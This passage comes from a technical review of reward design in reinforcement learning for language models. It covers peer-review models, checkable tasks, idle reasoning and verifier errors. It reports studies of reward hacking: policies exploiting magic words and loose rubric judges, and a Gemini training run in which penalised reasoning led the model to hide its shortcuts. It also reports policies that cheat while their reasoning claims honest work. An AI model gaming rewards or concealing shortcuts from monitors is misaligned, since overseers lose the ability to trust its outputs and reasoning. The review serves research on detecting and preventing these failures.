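| Suggestions | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| METEOR | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.063 | 0.034 |
| Reward with fitted weights | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
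| Reward with equal weights | 1.65 | 2.35 | 2.61 | 3.88 |

About 90% of REMOR-H's gain in its own reward after SFT came from the METEOR score. Taechoyotin and Acuna found REMOR-H's reviews too long, repetitive and hard to follow, and judged REMOR-U's more substantive. One would expect REMOR-H's reward weights to produce such reviews, because repeating the manuscript easily raises METEOR.

The evidence for these weights is weak. The data contained 130 comparisons, and the best fit predicted the votes with an F1 score of only 0.57. Other fits to the same votes gave METEOR a weight between 2.3 and 7.4 and criticism a weight between 0.01 and 1.5. METEOR needs a large weight to have any effect because its values are around 0.03, while those of the other components reach 0.8. This difference in scale explains only part of its weight, since METEOR still received 7.42 when the components were rescaled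 before fitting.

People may also have voted for reviews with high METEOR scores for reasons unrelated to overlap with the manuscript. In the earlier study, they preferred reviews from systems in which several AI agents work together. In a later comparison, two such systems had METEOR scores of 0.050 and 0.067, while human reviews had 0.029. If people liked those reviews for their detail, a model with only nine numbers as input would attribute the preference to METEOR.

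Even perfectly fitted weights would only describe which features went along with people's choices among existing reviews. Training then pushes those features far beyond the range that people saw, and the votes don't show whether readers would still like the result. Similarly, a weight near zero for criticism means only that criticism didn't help predict the votes, so readers might still reject a review without any. Taechoyotin and Acuna suggest that people react badly to criticism, but with so few comparisons, the weight could also be due to chance.

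Equal weights did better partly because they gave METEOR almost no influence on the total reward. METEOR scores varied by only a few hundredths, while the other components varied by several tenths. If the team had normalised each component separately, METEOR would have regained a ninth of the influence.

REMOR-U's eight shares add up to 3.85, so its average sentence carries nearly four labels, compared with 1.6 in human reviews. The policy evidently learned to write sentences that do several things at once. For example, Taechoyotin and Acuna quote the opening "The paper is well written but..." as good feedback, and it can earn credit for praise, presentation and criticism together. The reward does not measure whether the criticism is true. One of REMOR-U's lower-scoring sample reviews asks the authors to explain three types of velocity field but lists one of them twice ("NSV, NSV, TVF").

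Taechoyotin and Acuna's headline claim, that both models earn more than twice the average reward of human reviews, is correct. But they trained the models on this same reward and had also used it to select the top tenth of reviews as training data, while human reviewers weren't trying to maximise it. The result shows that GRPO can raise this reward. Finding out whether the models' reviews are better than human ones would require a blind comparison by experts, which Taechoyotin and Acuna acknowledge they did not run.

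### Checkable and open-ended tasks in one run

A developer can also train on a mixture of tasks, each with its own reward, instead of combining several scores for each output. GRPO compares rollouts only with others for the same prompt, so it never adds a verifier's 0 or 1 for a mathematics problem to a judge's 7 out of 10 for an essay.

*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on an open model with 11 billion active parameters, describes such a division. Programs check logic, code and exact instructions. A model compares science answers with the answer key, which worked 2% better on average than checking them with a rule. For open-ended prompts, a generative reward model compares each response with a fixed reference.

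The tasks can still have unequal influence on the policy. A mathematics problem stops affecting the policy once the policy solves it every time, whereas a judge with finely graded scores almost always finds some difference between essays. If half the prompts are mathematics and 60% of those are all right or all wrong, open-ended prompts make up 71% of the groups that still change the policy, rather than the 50% the designer intended.

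Mixing seems to do little harm, as the RLVRR team's mixed run suggested. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) compares several arrangements with a 4-billion-parameter model. When chat prompts replaced half of the mathematics prompts and one reward model scored all the responses, the policy gained 19.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 10.8 on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks of open-ended responses, with no loss in mathematics.

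Training in sequence can also work if the checkable tasks come first. A policy trained on mathematics with a verifier and then on chat with the reward model reached 83.2% on the 500 MATH problems and 14.7% on AIME, the best mathematics results of any 4-billion-parameter policy in the comparison. It also scored 80.3 on Arena-Hard, but only 48.8 on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for response length.

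## When the answer is checked but the reasoning is not

Mathematics has so far been the standard example of a checkable task, but only its answers can be checked. When the boxed number matches the reference answer, GRPO also reinforces the working above it, which the program does not check. A match is weaker evidence that the working is sound when the policy could easily have got the answer without it.

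### How much a match reveals

Information theory measures this in *bits*. An event with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit. If a problem has 1,000 equally likely answers, a blind guess has a 1 in 1,000 chance of matching the key, and a match carries about 10 bits. With four equally likely options, a match carries 2 bits.

An accept-or-reject decision carries much less. At a conference that accepts 30% of its papers, an acceptance carries 1.74 bits and a rejection 0.51, for an average of

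$$0.3\times 1.74 + 0.7\times 0.51 \approx 0.88$$

This is a maximum, because there is less to learn from the decision when something like the paper's topic makes it easier to guess. A policy that always says "reject" is right 70% of the time.

Suppose half of a policy's rollouts reason soundly and always reach the right outcome, while the other half skip the reasoning and make the best guess available. The rollouts that match would then divide as follows:

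| Outcome checked | How often a guess matches | Bits in that match | Matching rollouts with sound reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 1,000 answers | 0.1% | 10.0 | 99.9% |
| One of four options | 25% | 2.0 | 80% |
| Accept or reject, 30% accepted | 70% | 0.5 | 59% |

Even 59% is generous, because sound reviewers often disagree with the decision. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the second committee matched the first on 77% of papers. The disagreement expected from chance implies that each committee accepted about 23%, so a policy that rejected every paper would also have matched about 77% of the decisions. From these figures, knowing one committee's decision removes only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about the other's. Giving accepted papers more weight would keep the policy from gaining by always rejecting, but it wouldn't add any information.

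A review also contains several reasons. If it raises five objections, each of which may be sound or unsound, it takes up to 5 bits to specify which are sound. The decision supplies less than one bit. This information adds up over thousands of papers, but the policy learns from it only which objections tend to accompany rejection. A routine complaint that often appears in reviews of rejected papers can receive as much reward as the discovery of a fatal flaw. As this would predict, ReviewRL's rating reward alone did not improve its reviews.

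Ten bits are enough to rule out a lucky guess, but they can't show that the policy reached the answer by the reasoning it wrote down. That reasoning may be logically flawed even when the answer is correct, which Chen and colleagues call "spurious reasoning". It may also have played no part in producing the answer.

### Right answers with idle reasoning

In April 2026, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured how often this happens. Their first measure, *causal importance*, tests whether the model uses its reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, force the model to answer, and compare the probability $p_k$ of its eventual answer with the probability $p_T$ after the full reasoning:

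$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two probabilities are equal and grows as the difference between them increases. If the answer's probability is 0.9 from the first token to the last, the score is 0. If it is 0.1 for the first half of the reasoning and 0.9 after that, the score is 0.27 with base-2 logarithms.

*Sufficiency* tests whether a reader could follow the reasoning. After a program deletes the answer from the text, GPT-4o-mini tries to work it out from the reasoning, once with the question and once without. The score is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the test is lenient, because reasoning can pass with steps missing. It also measures clarity rather than validity, so a clear but wrong derivation can pass.

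They trained four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, using GRPO and a program that scored only the answer. The 40 tasks came from ReasoningGym, a collection of generated puzzles that includes counting letters, rotating matrices and solving small sudokus. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. Causal importance ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before it started to reason.

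A control experiment supports that reading. Yu and colleagues trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. Direct answering was about 5 percentage points more accurate on average on tasks where both scores ended below 0.15, while reasoning was 18 points better on the others. So the low scores mark tasks that the model could learn without reasoning, and rewarding the answer gave it no incentive to keep the reasoning meaningful. In an extreme case, the Llama model's entire reasoning for one type of number puzzle became "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its instructions.

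Both measures improved reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. They also improved on the hardest level of the MATH problems, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, causal importance from 0.23 to 0.51, and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Outcome rewards can evidently strengthen reasoning when the problem requires it. Current reasoning models are far larger than the ones tested, and developers mostly train them on hard problems, so the puzzle results may overstate the problem for mathematics. The results are more worrying for peer review, because a policy can probably produce a plausible rating from a quick impression of the manuscript. Its written assessment could then become as irrelevant to the rating as the reasoning was to the puzzle answers.

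The first remedy is a little supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues took eight tasks on which both scores had ended near 0 and had OpenAI's o3-mini write worked solutions. They trained the model to imitate the reasoning in these solutions but not the final answers. After reinforcement learning, the approximate scores were:

| Worked examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
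|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | Below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Before training, the model restated the instructions for a matrix task in general terms. After training on 64 examples, it wrote out the matrix after each operation. Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. Some of that gain may come from methods the model learned from o3-mini's solutions rather than from better use of reasoning.

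The other remedy needs no worked examples. It adds one of the two measures, with a weight of 1, to the reward for the answer. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, while accuracy stayed about the same as with the answer reward alone. To check that the policy wasn't raising sufficiency just by copying the question into its reasoning, Yu and colleagues also scored the text after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gain remained. But GPT-4o-mini both supplied the sufficiency reward in training and measured sufficiency afterwards. GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical scores, though both models come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses.

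Another drawback of the simple sum is that a wrong answer with clear reasoning earns 1, the same as a right answer with unclear reasoning. Rewarding clarity only when the answer is right would give the right answer the higher reward.

### Rewarding the steps

A more direct approach is to score the reasoning. Pan and colleagues define a *step-level reward* as a number $R_k$ given at the end of each reasoning step, and the model is trained to increase the expected value of $\sum_k R_k$. If a five-step solution goes wrong at the third step, an outcome reward of 0 discourages all five steps, while step scores of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0 allow training to reinforce the first two and discourage the rest.

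Simply adding up step rewards favors longer solutions. Ten trivial but correct steps earn 10, while a five-step proof of the same result earns 5. ProReviewer's step penalty avoids this because sound actions earn 0, so padding adds no reward. But a program can detect only faults such as a reference to missing evidence. Deciding whether a line of algebra follows from the line above usually takes a trained model or a person, and both make mistakes. If step labels have the 20% error rate that *DeepSeekMath* gave and the errors are independent, only 11% of ten-step solutions would have every label right.

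A rubric can tell the judge what the working must contain. One of the MATH problems used by Yu and colleagues asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le -|x|+3$. The region is a square with diagonals of length 3, so its area is 4.5. A rubric could require a solution to find where the lines meet, to work out the diagonals, and to derive the area from them. Consider these three responses:

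| Response | Answer only | Steps only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: derives 4.5 in full | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: states that the area is 4.5, with no derivation | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C: finds the corners and diagonals, then halves the area twice and gets 2.25 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A and B get the same score from the answer check, but B has a lower average because of its unsupported claim. Scoring only the steps would put C above B. This makes sense for teaching a method but is risky if the judge might accept a wrong derivation. Keeping the answer check in the reward limits that risk.

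It is less clear how much such rewards improve accuracy. The rewards for causal importance and sufficiency did not measurably improve it. The small gains from RLR3 and *GeneralThinker* may have other causes, because neither experiment isolated the effect of scoring steps. Better accuracy is therefore a weak reason to reward the steps, and the stronger one is that someone has to read or rely on them.

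### When the reward can see the reasoning

The policy that wrote Response B could learn to get the full reward either by deriving the area or by reaching 4.5 as before and then writing a derivation to go with it. A judge who sees only the text can't tell which it did. Penalizing a bad reasoning step has the same problem, since it can teach the policy either to stop taking the step or to stop writing it down.

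In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) cite a Google training run as a reason for not penalising what a model writes in its reasoning. In that run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the reasoning. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the penalty, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before.

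This was a small run and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But the comparison run is evidence against reinforcement learning in general being the cause. The pressure does not have to target shortcuts, either. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (a replication of earlier experiments with open models), policies trained with the usual penalty for drifting from the original model learned to cheat on their tasks while their reasoning described solving them properly. This is possibly because the original model would have written an honest attempt, so policies that kept writing one incurred little penalty.

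A designer has to choose between two risks. If the reward ignores the reasoning, the reasoning may become irrelevant to the answer. But if the reward depends on how the reasoning is worded, the reasoning may become a less truthful record of what the policy did, and people who monitor models lose a way to notice misbehaviour.

Some designs reduce both risks. The simplest is to choose problems that the policy can't solve without reasoning, such as the hardest MATH problems. To filter out problems that don't need reasoning, a developer can train a small model to answer directly and remove the tasks on which it does just as well. Fine-tuning on a few dozen worked examples also reduces both risks, because it shows the policy how to reason without later rewarding it for how the reasoning looks. The rise in causal importance suggests that fine-tuning changed how the model reached its answers as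 well as what it wrote.

When readers need reasons, the policy can give them in its output, where the reward can score them. A mathematics policy would write a full solution after its private reasoning, and a judge would grade only the solution. This arrangement suits peer review well because the written assessment is already part of the product. Citation checks, rubrics and tests with planted errors can all apply to the assessment while the reasoning block stays outside the reward. However, GRPO gives both parts the same advantage, so habits that earn a higher reward in the assessment may spread to the reasoning.

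Causal importance is harder to fake by rewording, because it depends on how the model's answer changes when part of the text is missing. As a reward, though, it favours delay over checking, because a policy that finds the answer halfway and spends the rest of its reasoning checking it scores about half as much as one that reaches the answer at the very end. It seems more useful as a measurement outside training. For a reviewing model, the test would cut off both the private reasoning and the assessment at various points and ask for the rating each time. If the rating is the same after the first paragraph as after the last, the criticisms in between probably did not affect it.

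## How training exploits errors in the reward

Every verifier makes mistakes, whether it is a program, a judge or a judge with a rubric. The damage depends on how often these mistakes occur and whether a policy can learn to cause them.

### Random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a verifier wrongly passes a share $a$ of bad outputs and wrongly fails a share $b$ of good ones. If the policy's true success rate is $p$, the verifier passes $(1-b)p$ of the outputs correctly and $a(1-p)$ by mistake. With a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, the expected reward is

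$$(1-b)\,p + a\,(1-p) = a + (1-a-b)\,p$$

Suppose a verifier accepts bad outputs at a rate of $a = 0.2$ and rejects good ones at a rate of $b = 0.1$, and each accepted output earns a reward of 1. A policy that succeeds half the time earns 0.55 on average. If its success rate rises to 0.6, it earns 0.62, so an improvement of 0.1 in success adds only 0.07 to the reward. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the constant $a$ but leaves the factor $J = 1-a-b$, the difference in expected reward between a good output and a bad one.

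Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how $J$ affects GRPO when the errors are random. If $J$ is positive, the policy still learns, but more slowly. If $J$ is zero, it drifts, and if $J$ is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. When they randomly flipped test results while training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python, the model switched from learning to unlearning at $J = 0$, as predicted.

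Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors, several of which show how much random error training can tolerate. One team reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes $J$ only 0.2. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 75.9% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model collapsed with 30% reversed. Results from Qwen models may also overstate this tolerance. In another experiment, completely random rewards raised a Qwen mathematics model by 21.4 points on the same problems, and the gain was largely absent in other model families.

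Wrongful passes can also do more harm than wrongful fails. In the Python experiments, at a $J$ of 0.3, the policy scored 14.6 when most errors were wrongful passes and 16.0 when most were wrongful fails, compared with 20.8 with no errors. The theory predicts the same final accuracy only if training continues long enough, and real training stops when the budget runs out.

### Errors that a policy can seek out

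The formula treats $a$ as fixed. But if the verifier's mistakes depend on a feature of the output, the policy can learn to produce that feature more often, and $a$ grows during training.

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) showed how training exploits errors in the reward, using sums of decimals, which a program can check exactly. They trained small models, whose accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90% with a correct verifier. They then added deliberate errors to the verifier. In one run, it passed any output that contained the word "python". According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% without the error. When the word was "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%.

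At the start of training, an ordinary output earned about 0.2 on average, while an output with the magic word always earned 1. Training therefore made the word more common, even if few outputs contained it at first. Once every rollout contains the word, all the rewards in a group are equal and give GRPO no further learning signal.

The two words led to different results because they appeared in different kinds of output. "Certainly" opened an otherwise normal solution, so the arithmetic stayed mostly right. "Python" came with imitation code followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with the *conditional advantage*, the average advantage that outputs containing a word or phrase would have received from a correct verifier. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to cause collapse, and those with a positive one tended to cause a plateau.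 Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage usually disappeared before they did harm.

The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. Accuracy plateaued when the verifier accepted answers close to the correct one on either side. Accepting close answers on only one side produced fewer errors at first but led to worse results, probably because the policy learned to overestimate or underestimate.

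Models more easily overcame errors in which the verifier rejected correct answers. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English. One of the two models learned to answer in Chinese, and the other learned to confuse the language detector by repeating English words. Both then learned the arithmetic.

Natural verifiers have similar weaknesses. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that rewarded phrases that usually introduce reasoning. After training against it, 94% of the policy's outputs were "Thought Process:". But a policy doesn't exploit every false positive. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), weak tests for programming problems inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2. Untrained models already wrote the kinds of wrong programs that passed, and training did not make these programs more common.

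### Why quality can rise first and fall later

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) summarises a typical pattern found in earlier work on learned reward models. As training continues, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the score from a more trustworthy "gold" reward model rises and then falls. This is called *over-optimization*.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, offer a simple account of the turning point. Let $P$ be the share of outputs that the verifier passes and $q$ the share of those that are wrong. If the verifier never fails a good output, the policy's true success rate is $P(1-q)$. For small changes, it falls when

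$$P\,\Delta q > (1-q)\,\Delta P$$

The left side is what the policy loses as wrong outputs replace good ones among those that pass, and the right side is what it gains from passing more often. Suppose the pass rate rises from 60% to 70% while the share of passing outputs that are wrong rises from 30% to 45%. The reward rises by ten percentage points, but the true success rate falls from 42% to 38.5%.

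Wrong answers that pass can also become more common during training, because they receive more of the reinforcement as their share of the passes grows. In a simulation by Moya and colleagues, both reward and correctness improved when 10% of the passes were wrong at the start. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. Wrong passes don't always become more common, because learning to be right can also make them less likely.

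### Scale AI's study of rubric rewards

Rubric verifiers make both kinds of error, and these errors are hard to tell apart from real progress. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, released in May 2026, researchers at Scale AI tried to distinguish the errors from the progress. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 12,519 medical prompts and, separately, on 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics from *RubricHub*. In each subject, GPT-4o-mini graded the responses in one training run and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B graded them in another. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 later graded responses against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

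Before training, the researchers compared each verifier with the panel's majority:

| Verifier | Subject | Agreed | Wrongly gave credit | Wrongly withheld credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9% | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8% | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 5.5% | 2.4% |

These are shares of all judgements, whereas $a$ is a share of the bad outputs and $b$ is a share of the good ones. If 30% of the medical criteria were really met, GPT-4o-mini's $a$ would be 10.3/70, or 15%, and its $b$ would be 6.8/30, or 23%. That makes $J$ about 0.63, compared with 0.82 for GPT-OSS-120B. If the errors were random, a model trained with the weaker verifier would have learned the same things somewhat more slowly.

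To see what happened instead, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier credited at one checkpoint but had not credited at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. They defined

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\text{weight of new credits that all three panel judges reject}}{\text{weight of all new credits}}$$

Suppose the verifier newly credits three criteria with weights of 5, 3 and 2. If the whole panel rejects only the first, the rate is 5 out of 10, or 50%. The measure is cautious because it counts only unanimous rejections, so if just two of the judges reject that criterion, the rate is 0.

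| Verifier | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rise in the exploitation rate under the weak verifier is more informative than its level, because a verifier's chance errors would produce some undeserved new credits even if the policy never changed. The rate can also rise because the policy has run out of real improvements, which seems to partly explain the rise here. The panel's scores for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while the weak verifier's scores kept rising. The exploitation rate rose similarly for larger policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters.

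The same pattern appeared on HealthBench, which was not used in training. The medical policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7%. It lost about a fifth of its gain, although the paper reports a quarter. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 31.9% and stayed close to that.

The exploitation that remained under the strong verifier is less certain. GPT-OSS-120B matched the judgments of medical and science experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of its "undeserved" credits may be the panel's mistakes.

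A language model sorted 53,447 undeserved credits into three kinds. The examples below apply them to a review of the chest X-ray paper with patients in both the training and the test data:

| Error | Share | Criterion | What the review contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a requirement | 36.0% | Says that patients overlap and that this inflates the accuracy | Only the overlap |
| Treating something implied as stated | 34.6% | Explains why the paper needs another baseline | A request for the baseline, with no reason |
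| Matching too loosely | 29.4% | Says that the same patients appear in both sets | "The data split raises concerns" |

The strong verifier made about a seventh as many of these errors, in nearly the same proportions. If a policy could earn credit this way, it would learn to write vague, incomplete points.

### When the rubric is the problem

The second failure in the Scale AI study appeared even with the strong verifier. The panel of judges compared medical responses from before and after training, both with and without the rubric. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On 304 of the 432 prompts where neither comparison was a tie, the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original model without it.

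Without the rubric, the judges also rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The weighting of the rubrics helps explain why the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria about avoiding errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of inclusion criteria that responses met from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) warns that a policy can also learn to make up for a missed critical criterion by meeting easy ones.

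However, the judges without a rubric had instructions that favored shorter responses. They were to treat conciseness as a quality, count false claims, and score a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. A response three times as long will contain more errors even if each sentence is just as reliable. In the study's analysis, responses that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more wrong claims, but not a higher share of them. The fall in factual correctness may therefore be partly due to length. Patients might still prefer the shorter answer, but the study doesn't include their opinion.

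The conflict was milder on HealthBench prompts, where 22.5% of the rubrics' weight went to avoiding faults. The overall rating fell by 0.24 instead of 1.02.

A rubric for peer review could easily have the same imbalance, since false or trivial objections are harder to anticipate than the flaws a review should mention.

### Planting a bias in the judge

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases the policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this by adding a known one. Their test environment, CHERRL, released in June 2026, uses the reward

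$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $r_{\text{clean}}$ is a judge's ordinary rubric score and $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature. The features were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular format. Hacking begins, by their definition, when the gap between the two rewards has widened and the feature has become common in high-scoring outputs.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model with each bias on two datasets, one of instructions and one of medical questions. It exploited the bias in six of the eight runs:

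| Dataset | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Step at which hacking began |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 |
| Medical | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio, measured over the first 60 steps before any hacking, compares the odds of the feature appearing in successful outputs with the odds in unsuccessful ones. Policies discovered a bias sooner when the feature already tended to accompany success, because the clean reward then also reinforced the feature. The result comes from only six runs, but it fits the role of the conditional advantage in the arithmetic experiments.

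The policy took 460 steps to find the most harmful bias, self-praise, so a short trial run could have missed it. Training with this bias lowered the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 36.1, while clean training raised it to 47.4.

Wang and colleagues also built an agent that looks for hacking in the training logs, without access to the clean reward or the planted feature. It compares early outputs with late ones and narrows down when the change began. Its best version misdated the change by 20 steps on average. A monitor that read each step in isolation missed three of the six cases. All six runs contained hacking, so this comparison can't measure the agent's false alarm rate. A bonus of 0.5 for one feature is also much simpler than the mix of small biases in a real judge.

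### Training beside an exact verifier

CHERRL's clean reward still depends on a model's judgment. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task in which a program can compute the true quality of an explanation. A set of rules allows or blocks a software agent's actions based on ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. The policy has to explain a decision by citing the features that determined it. There are only 124,416 possible cases, so a program can work out exactly which features those are.

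The true reward balances precision (the share of the cited features that matter) and recall (the share of the needed features that the policy cites). It also subtracts points for a wrong decision or excessive length. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps against verifiers that they had weakened in different ways, while the exact verifier scored every rollout. The model began at 0.731:

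| Verifier used in training | Chance of preferring the worse explanation | True score after training (one or two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0% | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 2–4% | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Checks only the decision | 50% | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 14% | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features settle the decision | 21% | 0.667, 0.639 |

The last verifier did not penalize padding, which means citing more features than the decision requires. If three features settle a decision, citing those three plus five others still earns the full score, but precision is only 3/8 and the balanced score is 0.55. The policy learned to cite more features, going from about 6 to 7.5 in one run and from about 5 to 8.6 in the other. In the first run, the weakened verifier's score on new cases reached 0.940 while the true score fell. A critic rewarded only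 for finding a planted error has the same incentive to pad.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed for a different reason. The policy nearly always got the decision right, so the rewards in a group were all the same and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifier with one rule missing gave scores far below the true ones but did no clear harm, because it ranked most explanations correctly. A language model judge that read the explanations also did no clear harm, and the final score was 0.865.

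The second column of the table can be measured without a training run. Arunkumar and colleagues wrote explanations with known faults and counted how often each verifier preferred the worse of two. They found that errors did more damage per wrong preference when the verifier scored explanations too high than when it scored them too low. A second implementation reproduced that difference and the harm from padding, but not the size of the harm. The padding reward lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original experiments and by between 0.017 and 0.096 in ten later runs, and several attempts to explain the gap failed.

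A designer could run the same check on a reward for peer review. The check would need a few dozen manuscripts, each with a sound review, a padded version, a vague version and a version with a false objection. If the reward scores the padded version higher than the sound review, there is little point in training on it.

### Remedies and their evidence

**Stronger verifiers.** Scale AI's comparison is good evidence that a better verifier reduces exploitation, but each setting had only one training run. Gupta and Joshi also cite a mathematics verifier that was far more accurate than a rule-based one but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. In another study they cite, fine-tuning a judge on phrases known to fool it prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge, but a new search still found phrases that fooled the improved judge between 9% and 31% of the time.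 One policy trained with judges that reason before scoring learned to write outputs that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation.

**Criteria for errors and verbosity.** A rubric that rewards only inclusion could be extended with criteria that penalise false claims and padding. Scale AI's researchers suggest this but did not test it. The shopping assistant described earlier offers some support, since five general criteria sharply reduced its duplicate recommendations and invented product identifiers. Giving more weight to the existing criteria about faults would probably not be enough. In the medical run, responses gained 14.9 points on the inclusion criteria and lost 2.0 on those about faults. If the two groups had equal weight, the trained model would still score 6.5 points higher, because the criteria about faults captured little of the decline that the judges saw. The method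 in *Rubric Dropout* has a similar limit, because leaving out criteria at random can't penalise a fault that no criterion mentions.

**A stopping signal.** If quality peaks partway through training, stopping there limits the damage, but the training reward doesn't show where the peak is. Scale AI's researchers propose the *self-internalization gap*, which needs no outside judge. The policy writes ten responses to each prompt with the rubric in its instructions. A program then calculates how probable the policy finds the same responses with and without the rubric:

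$$\Delta = \text{average}\left(\ell_{\text{without}} - \ell_{\text{with}}\right)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token. If $\ell$ is −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means the policy already writes much as it would with the rubric.

In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's marks at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of their peak. Under the weak verifier, the gap levelled off or reversed while the training reward kept rising. Using the gap to decide when to stop training helped only modestly. In the medical runs with the weak verifier, across three policy sizes, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the panel's reward, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the training reward's peak. The gap also can't be used to detect a bad rubric. Under the strong verifier, it kept improving to the end,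 even though the judges without a rubric preferred the original medical model.

**Correction from audits.** Moya and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee to find wrongly passed outputs from the verifier's feedback alone. Two situations can have the same prompts, outputs and rewards even if every passed output is right in one and half are wrong in the other. No method could tell them apart from the training records. The self-internalization gap is consistent with this result because it relies on an assumption, that the policy writes better responses when it can read the rubric. Scale AI's researchers confirmed this assumption with their panel.

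Extra information has to come from somewhere, and Moya and colleagues take it from audits, in which someone establishes whether a passed output is really correct. Their method, *projected audit correction*, changes the training update to

$$g - \lambda\,P_\perp \nabla p_H$$

where $g$ is the ordinary update, $\nabla p_H$ is the direction that makes the audited errors more probable, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. $P_\perp$ removes the part of that direction that would change the overall pass rate. If the verifier passes every good output, any probability that the correction takes from the errors must then go to correct outputs.

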